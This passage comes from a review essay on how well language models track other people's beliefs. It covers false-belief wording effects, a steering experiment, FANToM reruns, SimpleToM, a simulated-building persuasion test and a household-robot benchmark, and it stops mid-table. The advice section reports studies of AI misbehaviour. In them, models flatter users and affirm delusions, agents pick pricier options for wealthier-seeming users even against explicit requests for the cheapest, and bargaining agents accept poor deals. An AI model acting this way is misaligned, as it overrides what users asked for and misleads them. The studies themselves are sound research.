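Post-training changed the pattern without removing it. Van Duijn and others argued in 2023 that instruction training should help with theory of mind, because it rewards a model for working out what its user means. Instruction-trained models did better overall than base models, by 0.33 in log odds, and the action wording hurt them less on false beliefs. In the OLMo 2 family, however, post-training mostly helped smaller models on false beliefs. On true beliefs, it generally had little effect, but it clearly lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter model.

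Reasoning models improved more overall, by 0.74, but depended even more on the wording. Compared with base models, they lost a further 1.09 on false beliefs with the action wording, and 0.93 on true beliefs. These estimates are rough, since only OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 supplied reasoning models and the range for the true-belief loss is 0.11 to 1.73. A larger problem with applying them to ordinary use is that the team measured the probability of the next word, so the models never wrote out the intermediate steps they had learned to produce. The result describes how reasoning training changes a model's immediate guess.

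### Adding "thinks" inside the model

If the word "thinks" causes the errors, changing the model's internal representation of the wording should change its answers even when the text stays the same. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this on the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which had a particularly large gap between the two wordings.

At each layer, a transformer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team ran the model on pairs of passages that differed only in the wording of the last sentence, and subtracted the activations for the action wording from those for "thinks". The result is a direction inside the model that they call a "think vector". They then added it to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model read a passage. For each of the 12 scenarios they calculated the vector from the other 11, so that it couldn't carry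 information about the story being tested. The effect was strongest in layers 10 to 12:

| Passage | Effect of adding the vector on accuracy | Effect of subtracting it on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | rises | falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | falls | falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | falls | rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | rises |

Nearly all of these results fit the linguistic account. Adding the vector to a passage with the action wording pushed the answer towards the old place, as the word "thinks" does, and subtracting it pushed the answer back. The exception is the drop when the team added the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks". The team suggests that the model was close to its maximum there and that a redundant push only disrupted it.

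The experiment gives causal evidence, which the regression cannot, but it tested only one 7-billion-parameter model. It compared the altered model with the original, not with a model altered by a random vector of the same strength. The paired sentences also differ in more than one verb, so the vector may contain other information about their grammar.

Sahin and colleagues included control interventions in a similar experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They computed their direction from the difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, so it reflected what the character had seen rather than the verb in the question. In true-belief stories, the attention components that retrieve the answer normally focused on the current location. Adding the direction made them focus more on the old location, and subtracting it in false-belief stories had the opposite effect. The word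 "thinks" may act through the same mechanism as evidence about what a character saw, but the two teams used different models and did not compare their directions.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) helps explain why a verb near the end of a passage can matter so much. The study tested three 7-billion-parameter models on passages that included both what a character believed and what was true. It found that activations at the point of the question determined which of the two the models reported, and that these were separate from the activations that stored the possible answers. The wording of a question could therefore change the answer without changing what the model had stored about the story.

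### People, other verbs and other stories

Adults also do somewhat worse on the true-belief passages than on the false-belief ones, and the word "thinks" pushes them towards the old place too, so part of the models' error is human-like. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a far larger difference between the two kinds of passage in models than in people. Young children find false beliefs harder, so the two smaller OLMo 2 models resemble children more than the larger ones do.

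It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from "thinks", because the test has only two wordings and the other one may not be neutral. People can only get keys from where the keys are, so "Ed goes to get the keys from the" may favour the current place. The difference between the wordings could arise because "thinks" makes models less likely to name that place, because "goes to get" makes them more likely to, or both. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing more verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes".

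The verb "thinks" alone does not cause the error in every kind of story. In a test by Steele and colleagues, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. The passage ends with "Carol thinks the cup is". Carol's belief is true if she saw the last painter and out of date if she saw the first. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task reliably in both cases. The models with 3 billion parameters did not, and one scored 87% overall but differed by 28 points between the two cases. The good results fit the suggestion that the error requires both the verb and the familiar plot, since nobody in these stories leaves the room or moves anything. The task may also just be easier, because the stories are short and state directly who saw whom.

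### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues has 70 billion parameters and is well behind the best systems of 2026. Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" shifted the answers of all seven of the larger models they tested, but most of those were about the same size. For the leading commercial models, published scores often combine true-belief and false-belief stories. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,200 questions from BigToM, which mixes the two. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 85.1%, slightly below GPT-3.5, which is years older and scored 86.9%. Performance may not have changed on either kind of story, or a gain on false beliefs may have cancelled a loss on true ones.

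*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) separated the two in a game. The model and its teammate B play against two opponents in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Players put objects into these containers, move them, and enter and leave the room. At the end, the model learns that B must name the contents of one container and that a correct answer earns the team a point. The model can tell B what is inside for a half-point penalty, or pass without one. It should tell B if B's belief is false and pass if it is true. Always telling or always passing scores 50%.

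Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.7% when they had to act without writing any reasoning first. They typically erred by paying to tell B something that B already correctly believed. In one scenario, an opponent puts an orange in the bag while everyone watches, and then B leaves the room. Nobody touches the orange, but Claude still told B that the bag contained an orange. When Claude could reason first, it noted that B had seen the orange go in, and passed.

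A general tendency to share information does not explain this well. In a related task, B either had a false belief or was still in the room and so knew the contents. Claude scored 98.3% there, so it nearly always withheld information when B was present. The errors came when B had left but nothing relevant had changed, as if leaving the room were enough to make a character wrong. Claude also scored 100% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, so it could choose the right action once it had the right information. It is less clear what belief the models attributed to B. They named the object B had in mind correctly 99.7% of the time, but that figure covers only scenarios in which B was wrong.

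The game also provides the best evidence that the decline does not continue as models become more capable. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% without reasoning, and newer models generally did better on tasks about other players' beliefs. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. These models differ in far more than size, so the results don't contradict the decline within the OLMo 2 family, but they show that at least one recent model avoids the error even when it answers immediately.

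Reasoning helped most where the right action was to say nothing, for example because B already believed the truth. Before acting, the models typically wrote out what each player knew or believed, which gave them much the same list that had raised Claude's score to 100%. This fits de Haan and colleagues' view that reasoning is more likely to make models more reliable at finding the correct answer than to give them a new way of thinking about minds.

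## Who knows what in a group conversation: one test repeated after three years

Most of the stories so far say plainly who was in the room when something changed. In a group conversation, people come and go, and a listener has to notice that somebody who went for coffee missed what the others said. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models notice this. It uses conversations partly because written stories often give the answer away with a sentence like "Carlos did not see this", which people seldom say in conversation. The test is useful for studying scaling because it was repeated in 2026 on much newer models.

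### How FANToM works

FANToM has 256 conversations of small talk about subjects such as pets and personal growth, with up to five people taking part at once. A version of GPT-3 wrote them from templates. In one, Kailey steps away to get a coffee, and the others go on talking about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns. The model reads the conversation and then answers three kinds of question about this one fact:

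- **Belief.** What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" and "Kailey does not know the breed".
- **Answerability.** The model sees the question about the breed, without the answer, and lists everyone who could answer it correctly. It also gives a yes or no for each person separately.
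- **Access to information.** The model sees the question together with the answer, and lists everyone who knows this. Again, it also gives a yes or no for each person.

The correct list is Linda, David and Sally. A list with even one missing or extra name scores zero. The wrong belief option shares more words with the conversation than the right one, to catch models that only match words.

All of these answers depend on who was present when the breed came up, so anyone who has worked that out should get them all right. Kim and colleagues say a model has "illusory" theory of mind when it gets only some of them right.

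### Why the strict score is so low

To detect this, they use a strict score called "All". A model passes a scenario only if it answers every question correctly, not counting the belief question that it answers in its own words.

Suppose a test has ten scenarios with three questions each, and a model gets three questions wrong, so its average accuracy is 90%. If all three mistakes are in the same scenario, the model passes nine scenarios and its strict score is also 90%. If they are in three different scenarios, it passes only seven and its strict score is 70%. The possible drop grows with the number of questions per scenario. Kosinski's test has 16 prompts per task, and FANToM has about twelve scored answers for each fact, most of them yes or no.

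The 2023 results show the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers. In this table, the fourth row is the product of the first three, and the fifth is the lowest of those three.

| | GPT-4 (June 2023) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Belief question with two options | 73.3 | 93.8 |
| Everything right on who could answer | 28.6 | 90.6 |
| Everything right on who has the information | 29.0 | 90.6 |
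| Strict score if errors were independent | 6.1 | 77.0 |
| Highest strict score these figures allow | 28.6 | 90.6 |
| Actual strict score | 12.3 | 87.5 |

The calculation is rough because many scenarios have more than one belief question. But people came close to the highest possible score, so their few mistakes mostly fell in the same scenarios. GPT-4's mistakes were much more scattered.

GPT-4 lost most of its points when it had to list who had the information. It scored about 90 on the yes-or-no questions about who had it. With about four people in a conversation, GPT-4 should have produced a fully correct list roughly two times in three, but it did so only 36% of the time. The same judgement was apparently harder when it had to come up with the names itself.

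### The 2026 rerun

Lukas Frei reran the test on current models in 2026 and published the results on LessWrong, a discussion forum. To save time and money, Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of conversation lengths, kinds of belief question, and cases where people had or had not missed information. Frei also had a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, judge the answers, whereas Kim and colleagues had used fixed rules, such as searching an answer for "yes" or "does not know".

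GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 67.4%, which was 20 points below the human score. GPT-4 had scored 12.3%, 75 points below. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%, so the progress was not limited to one company.

The newer models still did better when choosing between two options than when listing everyone who knew something. Chance explains part of this gap, since a guess between two options is right half the time, while a group of four people allows 16 different lists. But humans scored almost the same on both kinds of question, so the format affects models' scores more than humans'.

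Frei describes two common mistakes. One is to treat latecomers as if they had heard everything. In one conversation, Nathaniel joins after Josue has talked about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed Nathaniel knew about the volunteering because Josue had shared it with the group.

The opposite mistake is to require explicit confirmation that somebody knows something. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she uses her own hard experiences to help others. Jada praises her for this in front of Cash. GPT-5.5 still did not conclude that Cash's beliefs had changed, because Cash had not said so. This mistake especially hurts performance on the list questions, where the models tended to leave out people who did know.

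Models already made both mistakes in 2023, but they more often listed people who did not know than left out people who did. When Kim and colleagues told them to think step by step, the models wrongly included fewer people, but most models wrongly left out more. Newer models' tendency to leave out people who know may therefore be partly a side effect of correcting the opposite mistake. It also resembles the true-belief errors in the last section, where models treated a character who had seen everything as mistaken.

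### How far to trust the comparison

The rise from 12.3% to 67.4% probably overstates the progress, because 12.3% is GPT-4's score when it answered directly. The same model reached 26.6% when told to think step by step, which is a fairer starting point if the 2026 models reasoned before answering, as many current models do by default. The 2023 scores were also unstable. When Kim and colleagues retested the same named version of GPT-4 in October, its score had fallen from 12.3% to 4.1% when answering directly, and from 26.6% to 14.8% with step-by-step reasoning.

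The new grader may also have raised the scores, since fixed rules can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Frei tested only current models, so scoring an old model with the new grader would show how much of the rise comes from the grading. Some earlier results suggest that much of the rise is real. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used 64 of the conversations and reported strict scores of 40.7% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and 44.4% for o1-preview. These scores fall between those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, as we would expect if models had improved steadily. De Haan and colleagues found that the lead of reasoning models, including o1-preview, over other models was clearest on FANToM.

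Leaked test data are harder to rule out. FANToM has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it, and such training can raise scores a lot. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, on some of the conversations and tested it on topics it had not seen. Its strict score rose from almost zero to 53.7%, twice GPT-4's best.

The human score is also uncertain. It comes from 11 computer science students who got 28 of 32 question sets completely right, with one student answering each set. With so few sets, the true figure could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. Even the low end is above GPT-5.5's 67.4%, but that score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The students also had an easier task, because they did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions. People are probably still ahead, but the lead may be smaller than 20 points.

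Some of the official answers are debatable. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves. Later Nina joins and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the official answer, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and Frei accepts that this is not obviously wrong. The confusion probably arose because the instructions to the model that wrote the conversations described everyone who joined as coming back, so people may say they are back even if they were never there before.

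A commenter on Frei's post argued that many of the failures might have a similar explanation. The test assumes one correct interpretation of who was present and what they heard, but a model may have a different, defensible one, for example because it is unsure who is who. Frei agreed that this was a competing explanation and suggested that such tests also examine a model's reasoning.

This objection is plausible for Nina but much less so for Nathaniel, whose identity is never in doubt. It also doesn't easily explain why the question's format matters. A model that interprets the conversation in an unusual but consistent way should give the same answer whether it chooses from options or writes a list. And if faulty official answers were very common, people would often disagree with them too. The students disagreed in only four of 32 sets, or one in eight, while GPT-5.5 failed about one in three.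 Faulty answers may therefore explain some of its failures, but probably not most of them.

### Other results for recent models

Two other 2026 studies used FANToM without the strict score. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 324 of FANToM's belief questions and had them reason step by step. GPT-5.4 got 88% right and Gemini 3 Flash 83%, compared with the students' 93.8% on questions of this type. Both models scored about 99% on short stories from BigToM, so conversations remained harder for them than stories.

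The difficulty does not seem to come from beliefs about beliefs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on questions about what one person thinks another believes, but only 77% on questions about what a single person believes. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on both.

Chung and colleagues report less encouraging results. On 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72.2%, below GPT-3.5's 77.6%. The models had to return only an option's label, which may have disadvantaged the newer one. Lei and colleagues also used a different mix of questions, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Still, the comparison between the two models shows that a newer model is not automatically better at this task.

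Models do considerably better when they work from a record of who heard what. In *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a separate model, o3, first turned each conversation into a record of what every person observed and did at each step, without seeing the questions. Adding this record to the conversation raised the strict score of the reasoning model o1 from 41.5% to 62.3%. Lei and colleagues had each model build a similar record for itself. The model listed the events, kept those a given person could observe, and assumed the person's other beliefs stayed the same. It then answered from that person's record alone. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 88% to 97.5%, although it used almost ten times as much text per question.

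As in Ackerman's game, the models could use the information well once they had it but did not reliably work it out. Keeping a record does not fully solve the problem, because a model still has to decide what each person heard. Lei and colleagues found that their method still failed when a model assumed that someone who caught only the end of a discussion had heard all of it, as Claude did with Nathaniel. This mistake was more likely when later remarks were related to earlier ones.

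FANToM is also easier than many real conversations, because the people in it have only just met and the model reads everything as an outsider. Two newer tests drop some of these simplifications. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests what assistants remember from long group conversations, with each question coming from a particular member of the group, and concludes that this kind of memory is "far from solved". In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models take part in the conversation and have to decide what to tell whom and what to keep private. The study found persistent weaknesses in how they did this. Both tests date from May 2026, so they cannot yet show whether these gaps are closing.

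## Using an inference about another person: tasks, robots and advice

Most of the tests so far ask a model to say what somebody knows or believes. In everyday life, people usually use that answer to predict what the other person will do, judge whether that person behaved well, or decide what to do themselves. A model that identifies a belief correctly may still get these further questions wrong because it ignores the belief when answering them.

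### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it off a supermarket shelf and walks to the checkout. The questions ask whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether, given that she paid, that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "knows", so a reader has to infer Mary's ignorance from ordinary knowledge of shops and sealed cans.

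A later version of the paper added newer models, up to GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ten of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (small) | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
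| Claude 3 Opus (large) | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI's large models made almost no mistakes about what Mary knows. Predictions of what she would do improved greatly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4. Judgements of whether a character's choice was reasonable were mostly far worse than guessing. Claude 3 Opus called the choice unreasonable in about nine stories out of ten, as if the character had known what the reader knows.

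The study includes a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Claude 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. In all four, the larger model was better at predicting behaviour, by 9 to 41 points, but worse at judging it, by 7 to 45 points. The biggest drop in judgement was in Llama 3.1, where the smaller model was probably guessing and the larger one was consistently wrong.

The design of the test makes the scores harder to interpret. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "not aware" would score 100% on the first question. Some of the near-perfect scores may reflect models' tendency to assume that characters have missed something, which caused many errors in true-belief stories. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since paying for mouldy food is a poor choice in hindsight.

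An experiment with reminders helps with the second problem. Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy then rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predictions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements, so it could interpret "reasonable" as intended once it was reminded of Mary's ignorance. GPT-4o and the large Llama model also predicted behaviour much more accurately, reaching 82.8% and 89.5%, but their accuracy on judgements stayed below 50%.

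A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped less than the reminder, because the model could skip the step of working out what the person knew. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the question is whether her neighbour will offer to help or call animal control. GPT-4o assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box, and chose animal control.

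These results fit those from group conversations, where models did better once the prompt included a record of who had heard what. A belief affects a model's later answers much more reliably when the text states it. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for motives. Models came much closer to a rational standard for weighing what people tell them when a simple intervention drew attention to the speakers' intentions and incentives.

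### Making somebody believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models that control a simulated building can make the people in it hold specific beliefs. The models can move people and objects between rooms but cannot persuade anyone by talking. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model can send both of them there, take Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or combine up to three goals that must all hold at the end. The test has 600 tasks, 120 in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception.

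Each task also has a question version, in which the model reads a finished story where the goal comes true and answers a question about every part of it. The model passes only if all its answers are right. The two versions allow a direct comparison between what a model knows and what it does. The percentages below come from the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

| Model | Passes the question version | Achieves the goal by acting |
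|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

The two Claude Haiku models, which are small and older, could neither answer the questions nor achieve the goals. Three of the newer models answered the questions well but achieved fewer than half of the goals. GPT-5 was slightly worse than those three at answering the questions, but it was as good at achieving the goals as at answering the questions.

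For GPT-5, however, the two abilities were almost unrelated. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, close to the roughly 269 expected if success in one version were unrelated to success in the other. This may be because a model answering questions has to follow the sequence of events in the story it is given, while a model that acts can choose a simple one. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may also make them better at tasks that require them to act.

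All the models, and people too, did better when the goal was to give somebody a true belief than a false one. For a true belief, a model only has to let the person watch, whereas a false belief requires hiding something at the right moment. The result therefore need not conflict with the errors that models make when they read true-belief stories.

Forty people recruited online provided the human baseline. Each passed two easy tasks, which screened out anyone who could not use the interface, and then did 15 tasks by dragging figures on a screen. GPT-5 was the only model to beat them. On false-belief tasks, people scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their scores did not differ significantly from Sonnet's.

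Slater and colleagues add that the models were less robust than people, because their scores varied more between the five settings. Over all tasks, the standard deviation between settings was about 5 points for GPT-5 and about 1 point for people. But much of GPT-5's spread could be due to chance, because each setting has only 120 tasks, and a model with its score could show a spread of up to about 4 points by chance alone. The setting probably does matter somewhat, because an analysis of all six models together found the hotel tasks slightly easier than the government building tasks and the wedding tasks slightly harder.

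GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of these tasks, but on only 64% of the questions about Mary's behaviour and 40% of those about whether it was reasonable. The most likely explanation is that the instructions in the building name the beliefs the model has to produce, so it can't overlook them, whereas the question of whether Mary will pay doesn't mention what she knows. The building is also simpler than real life because the characters do whatever the model tells them, so it doesn't have to predict what they would choose to do.

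### A robot in the household

A household robot usually has to notice for itself that somebody's belief matters. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a simulated robot. The model receives images from the robot's position and what the residents say, can look up memories of earlier days, and issues commands such as "say", "pick up" and "hand over". The 750 scored episodes are divided into six editions, each covering one week. Three editions follow ordinary households and together test 15 social skills. The other three focus on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on the customs of a family celebrating the Korean New Year.

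In a typical theory-of-mind episode, one resident has a rotten apple thrown away while another is out. When the second resident comes home and asks the robot to fetch the apple, the robot should explain that the apple is gone. To do this, it must remember what happened and realise that the second resident missed it.

A separate language model also judged whether the robot had attempted an appropriate response, even if the attempt failed. This distinguishes choosing the wrong response from failing to carry out an appropriate one. The table shows percentages over all six editions, weighted by the number of episodes.

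| Model | Attempts an appropriate response | Passes the episode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.1 | 76.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.3 | 83.5 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.5 | 75.9 | 9.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.3 | 69.3 | 10.0 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models became much better at deciding what to do, and the gap between making the right decision and achieving the right result shrank from 29 points to about 6. Much of the original gap had little to do with social reasoning. GPT-4o often wrote the robot's reply as plain text instead of using the "say" command, so the residents heard nothing. The software around the model also matters, as GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the household episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions.

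GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by only 1.5 points, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 4. The order also changes between editions. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on safety, and Claude Fable 5.2 tied with Grok 4.7 on the Korean customs. All the leading models did worst in episodes involving several people, such as those where people made competing requests. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the episodes involving several people, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71%.

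Theory of mind ranked 14th of the 15 skills, with an average pass rate of 66.1%. That figure covers only the three household editions and averages the best model from each of six developers, including Kimi K3 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, so it does not show how the leading models scored. Individual models' scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%, the widest range for any skill. These scores are rough, because each model had only 30 theory-of-mind episodes if the episodes were divided evenly among the skills.

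The same six models averaged 87.4% when they had to recall and use a resident's preferences or habits, and all of them did worse on theory of mind. So they probably didn't fail mainly because they forgot what had happened. They more often failed to work out what the event meant for somebody who had missed it, or to act on that. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is a gap between the models and people, and how much is due to difficult or debatable episodes.

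Newer models did better here even when they were much smaller. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, passed 60.5% of all episodes, while the older Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, passed 33.7%. Changes in training between these generations evidently mattered more than parameter count.

### Advice from one side of a story

The robot sees some of what happens, but an assistant that gives personal advice usually knows only what the user reports. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied 68,000 prompts and found that people increasingly ask models to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. To answer well, a model may have to infer what a partner or colleague wanted by relying on the account of a user who may have misread that person.

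Researchers can't normally check such an inference, because nobody knows for certain what the absent person wanted. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, describes a simulation that avoids this problem. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive, and that character interacts with others, one of whom represents the user. The simulated user then tells the assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive, which the researchers know because they chose it. They can also make the user insecure or overconfident to see how a slanted account affects the assistant.

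The team tested 12 models on more than 20,000 examples. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), the models were clearly less accurate when they had only the user's account than when they could follow the whole interaction. A biased account reduced their accuracy further. In some cases, the assistant reinforced an unfounded suspicion, for example by treating a helpful colleague as hostile.

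Part of this drop is unavoidable, because no reader can recover a fact the user leaves out, such as the colleague staying late to help. But the models also needed more detail than people did to reach the right conclusion. Longer conversations did not reliably help, even though the assistant could ask questions, because models tended to stay consistent with what they had said earlier. 凤凰网科技 gives no scores for individual models, so these findings don't show whether larger or newer ones do better.

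Other studies also found that models make poor use of extra evidence or of knowledge they already have:

- In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026), the best models predicted players' moves in a game almost as accurately as people did. Unlike people, they did not improve over repeated rounds.
- Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that a model could correctly criticise claims on their own that it had affirmed in conversation. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier replies outweigh a brief correction, but has not tested this, and most of the experiments used only one model.
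- *Beyond Words* (2026) tested 11 leading models on tasks where a user's own misunderstanding stands in the way, and found that they had significant difficulty identifying it.

Sycophancy may contribute, since *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) found that models soften their criticism when a user presents a story as their own.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and act on an inference it should have ignored. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 agents personal information about users, such as their emails, and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for users who seemed wealthier, although the requests were identical. Some did so even when the user had explicitly asked for the cheapest option. Larger and more capable models were no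 better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. These agents could use what they inferred about the user, but they gave it more weight than the user's request. Agents can also complete a task without serving the user well. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents that bargained for a user often accepted poor deals.

### Do understanding and behaviour improve together?

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure understanding and behaviour on the same material, and they point in different directions.

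*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models by having them play characters in everyday scenes. In one, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets Jamie, a former colleague whose job has become less secure. The model first writes what it thinks the characters feel, want and know, and then what Alex says or does next. People compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers turned the 17,676 votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent.

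Wang and colleagues conclude that all the models are much weaker at behaving appropriately than at understanding the scene. Their main evidence is that six of the ten most common themes in people's comments concerned behaviour, and that the comments on these themes were mostly negative. But people may comment more on what a character says than on the reasoning behind it, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how far behaviour lags behind understanding.

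They also argue that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving ability, or nearly independent of it. They cite models that match others on science and coding tests but rank well below them here. This shows that models with similar problem-solving ability can differ in social intelligence. However, "orthogonal" is too strong, because small models ranked at the bottom, as they tend to do on problem-solving tests too. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't measure how far any model is from people.

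*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say publicly if a reply has changed their mind. In the behaviour task, a model sees a post and two replies and must pick the one that changed the poster's mind. In the understanding task, it sees a post and one reply and predicts the poster's belief, emotion and intention in the next message, choosing from four options for each. *PERSO* contains 200 discussions and 1,200 questions about mental states.

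Performance generally rose with model size. The best model slightly beat the best human participant at picking the successful reply, but the best participant was better at predicting mental states. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models are better at inferring mental states than at using those inferences.

The human comparison is very weak, though, because it comes from three computer science students, who scored 40%, 65% and 75% on only 20 pairs of replies. Even the top score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 53% to 89%. Successful replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could raise its score somewhat just by preferring longer ones. Picking the better of two finished replies is easier than writing a persuasive one, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model can persuade people.

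Both benchmarks suggest that larger models tend to be better at social tasks, but neither establishes that understanding and behaviour improve at the same rate. Models have improved most clearly at carrying out a decision once they have made it, and at planning actions when the task states whose beliefs matter. GPT-5 had no measurable gap of this kind in the simulated building, and the leading models of late 2026 are almost as good at delivering a response as a robot as they are at choosing it. There is much less evidence that models have improved at considering a relevant belief without a prompt. GPT-5 still usually misjudged Mary's purchase, although it almost always correctly identified that characters like her were unaware. The best robot results suggest that newer models may have improved at this too, but no published study has yet compared old and new models on the same task with and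 without a reminder of what the other person knows.

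## Does longer reasoning help? Comparing reasoning models with their counterparts

Training models to write out intermediate steps has greatly improved their performance in mathematics and programming, but the results on social questions are mixed so far. Reasoning nearly eliminated the best models' errors in Ackerman's game, but Claude failed on two of Ullman's alterations to the false-belief story both with and without reasoning.

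To find out what reasoning contributes, researchers compare a model that reasons before answering with one from the same series that does not. The closest comparison uses a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, as Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3 allow, because the parameters stay the same. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 are less closely matched. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so the two share their pretraining but not their final parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 may differ in size and training data as well.

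Comparing one model with reasoning switched on and off still leaves some differences uncontrolled. De Haan and colleagues point out that Claude with reasoning off is not the same as its base model, so switching reasoning off does not undo the training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, and that different providers' settings are not fully comparable.

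### Two papers with opposite conclusions

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states, including beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing language models, with questions such as how Liam feels when he presses his friend Ethan to say what is wrong. HiToM uses stories in which people move an object between containers and leave one by one. Its questions are nested up to four deep ("Where does Lily think Jacob thinks the pepper is?"), with 15 containers to choose from.

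The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning.

| Pair | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|
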